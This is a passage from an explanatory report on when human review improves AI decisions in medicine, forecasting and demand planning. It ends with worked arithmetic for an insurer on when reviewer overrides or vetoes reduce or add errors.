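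This comes close to a direct test of what the humans contributed, because the supervisors received the AI's complete answer and the raters saw it with and without their changes. It may overstate the harm, though. Supervisors often shortened the AI's wordy notes, for example by deleting the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which might lower a rating even if the supervisor agreed with the diagnosis. The effect on treatment plans was smaller. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not replicate existing clinical practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

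The supervisors could also decline to send the AI's message, which they did in four scenarios. If they could only have declined messages, not edited them, they would not have made 13 diagnoses worse, but they could not have improved four either, and any unnecessary follow-up would have taken up the patient's time. Reviewing an AI consultation took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but independent experts approved of the supervisor's final decision in only half of the AI's scenarios. Their usual complaint was that the supervisor had not edited the notes appropriately.

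### Trials with real patients

In 2025, 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms by text to the AI system AMIE in the days before an urgent care appointment (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). A physician watched every conversation and could stop it if the patient or someone else was in danger of harm, if the AI caused serious distress or might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. No conversation met these criteria, but with only 100 conversations, the true rate of such problems could be as high as about 3%.

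The physicians who were watching couldn't rewrite AMIE's answers during the conversation, but they spoke to the patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed. Their main role was to prevent harm, which required them to recognise a dangerous conversation but not to be better than AMIE at diagnosis.

Eight weeks after the appointments, the researchers checked the patients' records and found that AMIE's list had included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know the source rated the diagnoses of AMIE and the clinic's practitioners about equally, but considered the practitioners' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective. The practitioners had received AMIE's conversation and list of diagnoses before the appointment, so their judgements were not independent of AMIE's. They had also met the patient. The study excluded mental health complaints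 and known pregnancies, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies.

Another study, in virtual urgent care, compared an AI's initial recommendations with the final decisions of physicians who had access to them. HealthDay reports that reviewers rated 77.1% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians' decisions. The AI's recommendation was better in 20.8% of cases and the physician's decision in 11.3%, with no difference in the rest. The physicians seem to have made the result worse more often than they improved it, but some may never have looked at the AI's recommendations.

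The AI company K Health funded the study. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the complaints were simple and that the reviewers were not blinded. The AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, and its 77.1% excludes those cases. A service that used only the AI would still need another way to handle them.

Larger sets of records often show only whether physicians and AI agreed. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. Because the clinicians could see the list, this figure does not show how often they or the AI were right.

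The strongest evidence about patient outcomes comes from Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's primary care. The AI analysed their notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore.

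The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

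The AI did improve the written record. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the AI. This did not clearly reduce treatment failures, perhaps because most patients in both groups recovered without treatment failure, recovery depended on much besides the consultation, and officers often failed to act on good advice.

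The expert panel examined 1,000 cases in which the AI gave a red signal. It judged about 92% of the AI's advice to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, but the panel considered their response justified in only 284 of the 1,000. Even if all 195 full acceptances were among the 716 unjustified responses, the other 521 would be cases in which the officers departed from the advice, out of 805 such cases. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it cannot show whether patients would have done better if the officers had always followed the advice.

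### Radiology

Radiology needs separate treatment because much of its evidence concerns image classifiers, which estimate from an X-ray how likely it is that the patient has a particular condition. Radiologists may also know the patient's history and why another doctor ordered the scan, which these classifiers lack. Human input therefore has a better chance of improving the answer than in a vignette trial, where the person and the AI read the same prepared text.

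In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information available to professional radiologists. Giving them the patient's context made their assessments more accurate, but giving them the AI's predictions made no difference on average. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same results.

Moehring described the experiment in more detail to Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. It involved more than 225 radiologists, and the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them, so those radiologists would have been more accurate if they had simply copied it. They did move towards its predictions. This helped when the predictions were confident, especially when they confidently ruled out a problem, but uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

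Two mistakes produced this pattern. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction, and they treated it as separate evidence although they and the AI had examined the same X-ray. Amin and colleagues modelled this second mistake, double counting, and here it was observed in professionals. In Moehring's experiment, fact-checkers also relied too little on the AI, but chiefly because they overrated their own information. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right and undervalued the AI's. Training that only makes people more modest about their own ability would therefore probably do little for the radiologists.

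Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, each case should usually go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Radiologists would keep some cases where they have useful context, and the AI's answer would be used unchanged in others. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment with Agarwal, and Eric Topol also argue for a division of labour. Mammography triage is one form of this.

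AI assistance can still help less experienced radiologists. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), two junior radiologists independently reported on each patient's chest X-ray, and one of them could edit an AI-generated draft. The AI-assisted reports were better on average, and in 52.7% of comparisons at least three experts preferred the assisted report. A senior radiologist revised and finalised the reports before clinical use. The result supports giving drafts to junior radiologists, but comparing assisted with unassisted juniors does not show whether their edits improved the drafts.

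### The argument that supervision will make care worse

In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together, so physicians who correct it are likely to make care worse. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving while physicians who rely on it may lose skill, as some endoscopists already have.

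Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes three studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which makes the comparison a poor guide to ordinary practice. The third was a trial with real patients, who reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days with a voice-based AI and more than 56 days with standard care.

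The essay relies on the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies for its claim that physicians make the AI's results worse. The meta-analysis found that adding a human lowered performance when the AI was better than the human, but most of its experiments used older classifiers and many had nothing to do with medicine. The clinical review found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone, which doesn't show that they did worse. In the two later vignette trials with GPT-4, the assisted physicians scored slightly below the model, but the differences were not statistically significant. The gap in the Goh trial was much larger, at 16 points, but the physicians there never saw the answers on which the model scored 92%. The sign-off study is better evidence of harm, because the edits made diagnoses worse about three times as often as they made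 them better.

In an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel argued that the better the AI becomes, the more likely a physician's correction is to be a mistake, and gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. His argument holds if physicians keep changing right answers at a similar rate, which only a trial can test.

The essay applies its conclusion to people "in (or on) the loop to correct AI errors". The trials of physicians in this section mostly tested people who wrote or changed the answer. They provide little evidence about a physician who can only stop a dangerous consultation, as in the Boston study, or one who checks a sample of past cases and can suspend the system. A hospital could accept that physicians should stop correcting individual diagnoses and still keep them in charge of the AI.

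Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations. They also note that physicians matched or exceeded AI in a few recent studies, that language models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, and that people still have to perform surgery and many other procedures. They forecast that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some clinical tasks, and maybe many, by 2030.

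Some of them would benefit financially if regulators accepted the argument. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI-based primary care company whose chief executive is Neal Khosla. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile response to the essay. These interests are a reason to check the essay's selection and interpretation of the studies, but they do not affect the results of trials that other people ran.

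The American Medical Association (AMA) published its own framework on AI in the same week. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the framework describes human connection, clinical judgement and responsible stewardship of technology as lasting duties of physicians. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said physicians must stay in the loop and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test is practising medicine. The American College of Physicians also holds that AI should complement clinicians' decisions, not replace them.

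Whyte is right that medicine involves more than diagnosis. A patient may want a physician to explain the options, and someone has to answer for the care. But neither requires the physician to edit a diagnosis that the AI is more likely to get right. The AMA's position would be a stronger reply to the essay if it included evidence that physicians' changes improve the AI's decisions.

Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects more specifically that, in decades of attempts to improve the quality of healthcare, hospitals have often raised their scores on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, without making patients healthier. Most of the evidence for AI also concerns such steps, and Ranji points to the Kenyan trial, where the notes improved but the rate of treatment failure did not clearly change. That trial is weaker evidence against the claim that AI alone would be better,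 because its clinicians could ignore the AI and frequently did. Topol, quoted by Southwick, calls the claim unproven because the studies did not take place in real-world medicine.

The vignette evidence also has a practical gap, because clinicians had selected and written up the relevant facts before GPT-4 received the cases. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis without physician oversight. The AMIE studies partly fill the gap, since AMIE collected the history itself, but they do not show how patients would fare if nobody reviewed its conclusions.

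A trial could answer this by randomly assigning suitable patients to the AI alone, the AI with a physician who can edit its decisions, or the AI with a physician who can only block them, and then tracking the patients' health. Emanuel told Southwick that the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules is holding back tests in real clinics. According to epocrates, existing liability rules are written for care supervised by a clinician, and there is no payment category for care without one. Utah's plans for autonomous AI care may provide some of the missing evidence if the state also collects outcomes for a comparison group.

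## What forecasting teams and business forecasts show

Most of the medical trials relied on experts to judge the answers. Forecasting depends less on expert judgment because forecasts can be checked against what happens. If a person and an AI both estimate the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month, everyone will know in a month which was closer. The AI can't have learned the outcome from its training data, because nobody knows it yet. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

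### How AI compares with the best human forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals do not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through lucky guesses on the questions used to compare the teams. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus compares the teams using its own head-to-head score, where zero means they did equally well and a negative score means the bots did worse.

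| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the Q2 2025 tournament, Metaculus saw no clear sign that the bots were catching up with the professionals. By their next contest, in spring 2026, the gap had almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie in summer (p = 0.935), which does not prove that the teams are equally good. The confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been somewhat better.

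Part of this success comes from averaging the bots' forecasts. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, and in summer four still did. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the best ten scored −0.26.

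The gap between AI systems and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments) has also narrowed on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

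Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, and that the institute uses a statistical method to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally do better when they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable, and the institute had listed the age of the human forecasts among its caveats. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus results do not have this problem, because the professionals and the bots forecast the same recent questions.

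ForecastBench also shows that machines can make a good forecast worse by changing it. On market questions, it supplies the market's price from ten days before the deadline. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the data, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score about 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. ForecastBench's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price helped them, but copying it would have helped more. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than the copied price. The superforecasters, who had also seen the price, beat it by 4.7 points, and Cassi's system by 5.7.

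### Teams that mix people and AI

A head-to-head contest between two teams does not measure how accurate their combined forecasts would be. Two equally accurate teams score near zero against each other whether they make the same mistakes or entirely different ones, but combining their forecasts helps much more if the mistakes differ. By the weighting formula given earlier, an equal average would cut the error variance by 20% if the correlation between their errors was 0.6, but by only 5% if it was 0.9.

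One of the largest tests of a mixed system took place before modern language models. From April to November 2019, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran a trial in its Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, describe a system that combined forecasts from online workers with those of statistical models on 398 questions. Its Brier score was 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for a separate group of people without any models. (These scores use a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 2.)

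Little of this 10% improvement came directly from the machines. The best version of the hybrid system used the forecasts of both groups of people, so it had about twice as many human forecasters as the control. When Benjamin and colleagues combined all the human forecasts with their own averaging method and left out the models, they got about 97% of the improvement. The models may have influenced the human forecasts indirectly, since many participants could see the models' predictions before answering. Even so, the trial is better evidence for careful averaging of many people's forecasts than for combining people with machines.

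*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as assistants to 991 people, who each answered six forecasting questions. Strong models improved participants' accuracy by 24% to 28% compared with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. One strong assistant helped even though it was instructed to give overconfident advice and neglect how often similar events happen. Excluding one unusual question that considerably affected the results, that assistant improved accuracy by 29% and the other strong one by 41%. These comparisons are with people using the weaker model, not with the AI alone.

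A more recent pilot by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, also measured how the AI did alone. Ming recruited 78 people for the main study and put them in teams of three, some with access to a language model and some without. Each person gave their own probabilities for ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Ming then sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had used it. The table multiplies Brier scores by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

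| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| "Automators", who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| "Validators", who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| "Cyborgs", who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The Automators' score was nearly twice as bad as the model's, although Ming describes them as having matched it. The Validators would have done better by answering 50% every time. The 42 people with AI averaged between 13 and 14, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the AI alone. A manager would have got a better forecast by using the AI's answer directly than by giving everyone an AI and asking them to use their judgement.

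The nine Cyborgs were the exception. According to notes on how they worked, they explored what might intervene or what the market could be missing, while the AI handled the data. They scored higher than the others on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's perspective. But their advantage over the average AI was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), and they did slightly worse than the market price. Ming also identified the groups afterwards instead of assigning people to a way of working. Participants were in teams of three, so the nine may have come from as few as three teams. The result is a good reason to run the larger, preregistered study that Ming is planning, but it is too weak to justify choosing forecasters by personality.

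Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied the opposite situation, in which the AI was the weaker forecaster. They started with existing forecasts for 4,974 yes-or-no questions, mostly from prediction markets and forecasting crowds, and the rest from statistical models. The best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than these forecasts, but adding the language models still improved the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

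A weaker forecaster can help improve a stronger one's forecasts if its disagreements tend to be in the right direction. Suppose a market gives each of a group of events a 70% chance, an AI gives each a 55% chance, and 65% of them happen. The AI is twice as far off as the market, but moving the market's forecast a third of the way towards the AI's would make it exactly right. Moving it all the way would make it worse, so Tiwari and colleagues used earlier results to estimate how far to move the forecasts from each source.

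The correction was usually small where many people had already contributed. The language models' combined weight averaged about 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants, and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, the source with the most questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. A separate test on 1,173 later questions also gave a positive but inconclusive result. The models were fairly small and could not search for news, so stronger ones might deserve more weight.

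The models also had to answer before seeing the existing forecast. When they saw it first, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half. The same would probably happen if a person saw the AI's forecast first.

This can also distort the average of several people's forecasts. If ten forecasters each move halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, the average of their answers gives the AI half the total weight and each person's own estimate one-twentieth, whatever their relative accuracy. *Enhancing the Wisdom of AI-Assisted Crowds* proposes a correction that moves the final average towards or away from the average of the forecasts people made before seeing the AI's. In three laboratory experiments, the corrected forecast was at least as accurate as the AI alone, and often more accurate. This is one of the few results here in which participants who were not specially selected helped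 improve on an AI's forecast, and a formula decided how much of their input to use.

### Adjustments to sales forecasts

For decades, companies have used software to predict how much of each product they will sell, and planners have changed the predictions. Sales figures then show which was closer. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 such forecasts from a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical company and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Modern AI can often beat the conventional statistical software they used, but the planners' habits are still instructive.

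On average, planners changed 75% of the forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Most of the benefit came from large changes, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because a planner who makes a large change risks embarrassment, and so usually has a good reason for it. If so, telling planners to make bigger changes probably wouldn't help, because it wouldn't give them better reasons.

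The direction of an adjustment mattered even more. Planners were much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, as when the software predicts sales of 600, the planner raises this to 650, and the company sells 580. If the three companies had allowed only reductions, the improvement would have been over 20 points instead of 3.6. The obvious explanation is optimism, particularly about promotions.

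The measure may exaggerate this contrast. Percentage errors penalise high forecasts more heavily, because a forecast can be at most 100% too low but any percentage too high. This asymmetry does not explain why planners so often raised a forecast they should have lowered. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of the same data, also found that increases went in the wrong direction more often than reductions did.

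The pattern has held up reasonably well. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human changes improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Increases were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while large decreases usually improved it. Statistically correcting for the planners' biases improved the adjusted forecasts, which suggests that companies can sometimes benefit more from correcting human input than from accepting or rejecting it whole.

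In two studies, people made AI forecasts less accurate overall when they changed them. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) examined more than 1.4 million decisions at a bakery business over 69 months. Staff soon came to rely on a new AI system, and forecast errors fell, but errors rose overall when staff overrode it. *Modern Centaurs* (Beese and Fahse, 2023), a separate study of sales forecasting, also found that human changes consistently reduced accuracy. Participants at first underestimated the AI and overestimated how much they could improve on it, but these misjudgments faded quickly with experience, and the combined results got better.

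### Forecasts that serve another purpose

The AI in the bakery study was meant to reduce forecast errors and so avoid baking too much, but its forecasts fell over time and sales fell with them. If a bakery makes 80 loaves because the forecast is 80, and customers would have bought 100, it sells 80 and the forecast looks perfect. The next forecast may then start from a figure that is already too low. The results show that forecast error was an incomplete measure of what the business wanted, though Fahse and Schmitt do not conclude that the overrides were right.

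The retailer in the Fildes and Goodwin study had a different problem. When its planners raised forecasts, they increased the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. They were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, which is higher than the most likely level of sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to be safe. They still called this number a forecast, so other managers could easily mistake it for expected sales.

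Fildes and Goodwin recommend estimating the most likely demand first and then adjusting for the costs of having too much or too little. This separates the estimate, which the software may do better, from the adjustment, which is the managers' decision. A manager can accept a forecast of 500 units and still order 550 because running out would annoy regular customers. The forecast stays as accurate as it was, and everyone can see why the manager ordered 50 more.

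Other changes reflect aims that the software leaves out. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* describes supermarket managers who regularly moved automated orders from busy days to quieter ones, which could be sensible if the ordering system ignores how much work a delivery creates. But people can also pursue aims that the company does not share. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who made forecasts worse by giving in to the preferences of independent store owners, who were worried about cash and regarded the model as a sales ploy.

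### What people knew that helped

A company can avoid some of these problems by measuring profit instead of forecast error. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts reduced overall profitability by 5.77% when they could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

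A likely reason is that past sales are a poor guide to a growing product's future sales, and merchants may know things about the product that are not yet in the data. For an old product with years of steady sales, the tool already has most of the relevant information. The average loss would have justified ending all overrides, but allowing them only for growing products would have kept the part that made money.

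Planners can also know about an event that the software has no record of. Fildes and Goodwin mention a promotion planned for next month and a competitor's upcoming price cut. Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg cues". A formula may correctly predict that somebody goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg can safely predict that they won't go this Friday. When planners adjust a forecast because of such a fact, the change is usually large, which fits the results on the size of adjustments.

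Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025), in *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, combined interviews with data on almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain. They found that bakers deliberately overruled the AI because of things they noticed on the spot, including through their senses, and because of the values of their craft. The interviews explain these decisions, but a baker can have a sincere reason for overruling the AI and still make the forecast worse.

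General uncertainty is a much weaker reason to involve a person. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared different levels of human involvement in demand forecasts for about 1,888 products that a large consumer goods company supplied to a Chinese online retailer. Human involvement helped most with long-term forecasts when uncertainty was low. It was least likely to help with short-term forecasts when uncertainty was high, although that may be when managers most want to step in. The study statistically matched similar products, so unmeasured differences between them could have affected the results. But the results are consistent with what Fildes and Goodwin saw in review meetings, where planners found explanations for random swings in the sales graph and then adjusted the forecast to fit them.

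People do not always use extra information well. In the 2025 reanalysis, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the software lacked. The planners seemed to respond more to irrelevant or less informative cues. People's information advantage is also shrinking, because newer systems can search for information. The bot that won Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament ran several news and web searches before each forecast. A bot like that could find a publicly announced price cut, but it would not know about an unannounced promotion unless somebody gave it access to the marketing plan.

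To find out which kinds of knowledge help, a company needs to record the reason for each change and later compare the original and changed forecasts with actual sales. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they studied in person did so effectively.

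## The veto and how accurate it must be

A reviewer at the insurer can accept or reject each of the AI's answers without offering an estimate of their own. Reviewers use this veto only when an answer looks wrong, but they also reject some answers that were right. When the AI makes few errors, even a small number of these mistaken rejections can outweigh the errors the reviewer catches.

### The break-even rule for overrides

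Let e be the share of claims that the AI gets wrong, d the reviewer's hit rate and f their false rejection rate. Suppose each claim is either valid or invalid, so that overriding the AI means giving the opposite answer. The reviewer then corrects every wrong answer they reject and spoils every right one. As a share of all claims, they correct e·d and spoil (1 − e)·f. If all mistakes cost the same, overrides help only if:

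e·d > (1 − e)·f

In the running example, the AI decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 200 wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of these errors, or 120, and misses 80. The reviewer also rejects 4% of the 9,800 right answers, which creates 392 new errors. The insurer ends up with 472 wrong decisions a month instead of 200.

To break even with the same hit rate, the reviewer would have to cut their false rejection rate to 1.2%. Even a reviewer who caught all 200 errors could wrongly reject only about 2% of the right answers and still break even. If the AI got only 0.5% of claims wrong, the break-even rate at a 60% hit rate would fall to 0.3%.

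Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of the reviewer's rejections are justified. Here, 120 of the 512 rejections (23%) are justified. An insurer can estimate this share by establishing the right answer for a sample of rejected claims.

A high hit rate is not enough to recommend a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy*, which tests language models as overseers, explains its scoring using the example of a 99% hit rate and a 58% false rejection rate. An overseer with those rates would catch 198 of the insurer's 200 errors but also reject 5,684 right answers.

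The rule is too generous to reviewers when there are more than two possible answers. A handler may correctly reject a payment of £1,200 but replace it with another wrong figure, so the payment is still wrong after the override.

### When some mistakes cost more than others

Overrides help if e·d·B is greater than (1 − e)·f·C, where B is the average harm from the errors that the reviewer corrects and C is the average harm from the errors they create. This reviewer creates 392 errors for every 120 they correct, so their overrides help only if the errors they correct are, on average, at least 3.3 times as harmful as those they create.

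When one kind of error does more harm than the other, it can make sense to allow overrides in one direction only. Suppose refusing a valid claim does five times as much harm as paying an invalid one, and the AI's error rate and the reviewer's override rates are the same for refusals and payments. For every 1,000 refusals, the reviewer corrects 12 wrong ones, which prevents 60 units of harm, and overturns 39 right ones, which adds 39. For every 1,000 payments, the reviewer's overrides prevent 12 units and add 196. The insurer should let this reviewer overturn refusals but not payments.

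A reviewer should override the AI on a single claim if the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds C/(B + C), which is 50% when B and C are equal. With the five-to-one ratio, the threshold is about 17% for overturning a refusal and 83% for stopping a payment.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* applies this kind of reasoning to bail in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the risk tool tended to be harsher than the judge. For failure to appear in court, the data favoured the judge's own decisions if an unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release without it. For new violent crime, the data favoured the judge's decisions even if an unnecessary cash bail was considered only 0.35 times as bad. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the data did not clearly favour the tool at any ratio.

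An organisation should decide for itself how serious each kind of mistake is, because a reviewer's personal stakes may be different. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the decision. A claims reviewer who is blamed for bad payments, but never for delays, has a personal reason to reject too many claims.

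Reviewers may also miss the errors that matter most. Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If that happens at the insurer, B will be lower than the average cost of the AI's errors.

### Replacing the override with a veto

Now suppose the reviewer can only block an answer, and an independent second check decides the 512 blocked claims with 90% accuracy. It gets about 51 wrong. With the 80 errors the reviewer missed, the total is about 131, compared with 200 for the AI alone and 472 when the reviewer could override the AI. The reviewer is no more accurate than before, but the second check keeps most of their false alarms from becoming wrong decisions.

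The second check can be much less accurate than the AI and still help. The AI is right on 98% of all claims but only 77% of the blocked ones, because the reviewer is much more likely to block a wrong claim than a right one. Any second check that gets more than 77% of the blocked claims right will therefore reduce total errors. With a 90% accurate check, the reviewer could wrongly reject up to 11% of right answers before the arrangement did harm, up from 1.2%.

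A veto can still become harmful as the AI improves. The table shows wrong decisions per 10,000 claims, with the reviewer's rates unchanged.

| Arrangement | AI gets 2% wrong | AI gets 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 50 |
| Reviewer overrides | 472 | 418 |
| Reviewer vetoes, independent second check is 90% accurate | 131 | 63 |
| Reviewer vetoes, second check always sides with the reviewer | 472 | 418 |
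| Reviewer vetoes, second check always sides with the AI | 200 | 50 |

With the better AI, the second check would have to get more than 93% of blocked claims right. These claims are probably harder than average, so an insurer should measure accuracy on them rather than assume that a handler who is right 92% of the time overall will do as well.

If a review takes six minutes and a second check takes 45, the veto requires about 1,384 hours of work a month to avoid 69 errors, or about 20 hours per error. That much work may be reasonable if an error can leave a family without a home, but not if it usually means overpaying for a carpet. The 512 customers whose claims the reviewer blocks must also wait for a second check, although the AI's original answer was right for 392 of them.

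These results depend heavily on the second check being independent. If it simply repeats the reviewer's verdict on about a fifth or more of the blocked claims and is 90% accurate on the rest, the benefit over the AI alone disappears. This could easily happen if the second checker reads the reviewer's notes first, or assumes that a blocked claim must have something wrong with it. It would help to withhold the notes until the checker has reached a decision, and to tell checkers that the AI was right on most blocked claims. If the second check is done by running the same AI again, it may repeat its original mistakes, so the insurer pays for the checks and gains little.

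The reviewer could also work independently of the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analyses a design in which a second person breaks the tie when the first person and the AI disagree. If the insurer used handlers who were each right 92% of the time, and all errors were independent, the first handler and the AI would disagree on 968 claims. The tie-breaker would get 77 of those wrong, and the first handler and the AI would both be wrong on another 16, for a total of 93 errors. This is fewer than with the veto, but a handler has to decide all 10,000 claims from scratch. People also tend to find the same claims difficult, so the real number of errors would probably be higher.

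### What happens while a claim is blocked

If the AI has approved £1,200 for water damage and a person blocks the payment, the customer has to wait. A wait of a few days is usually tolerable, but it may do more harm than a small overpayment if the customer needs the money for somewhere to sleep. The insurer could pay the undisputed part and hold back the rest.

In some systems, stopping halfway is dangerous. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes independent safety systems in chemical plants that respond to conditions such as pressure, temperature or a gas leak, and bring the equipment to a predefined safe state even if the main controls malfunction. An organisation that gives somebody a veto should likewise decide in advance what state the veto leads to, because a person who has just noticed a problem may not have time to work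 it out.

The veto can also come after the decision. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, includes expert approval before the system acts and a fallback to the state before the AI's decision. Reversal works well when it is easy and complete. An insurer can withdraw a refusal the next day but may never recover money paid to a fraudster, so it has more reason to review payments than refusals before they take effect.

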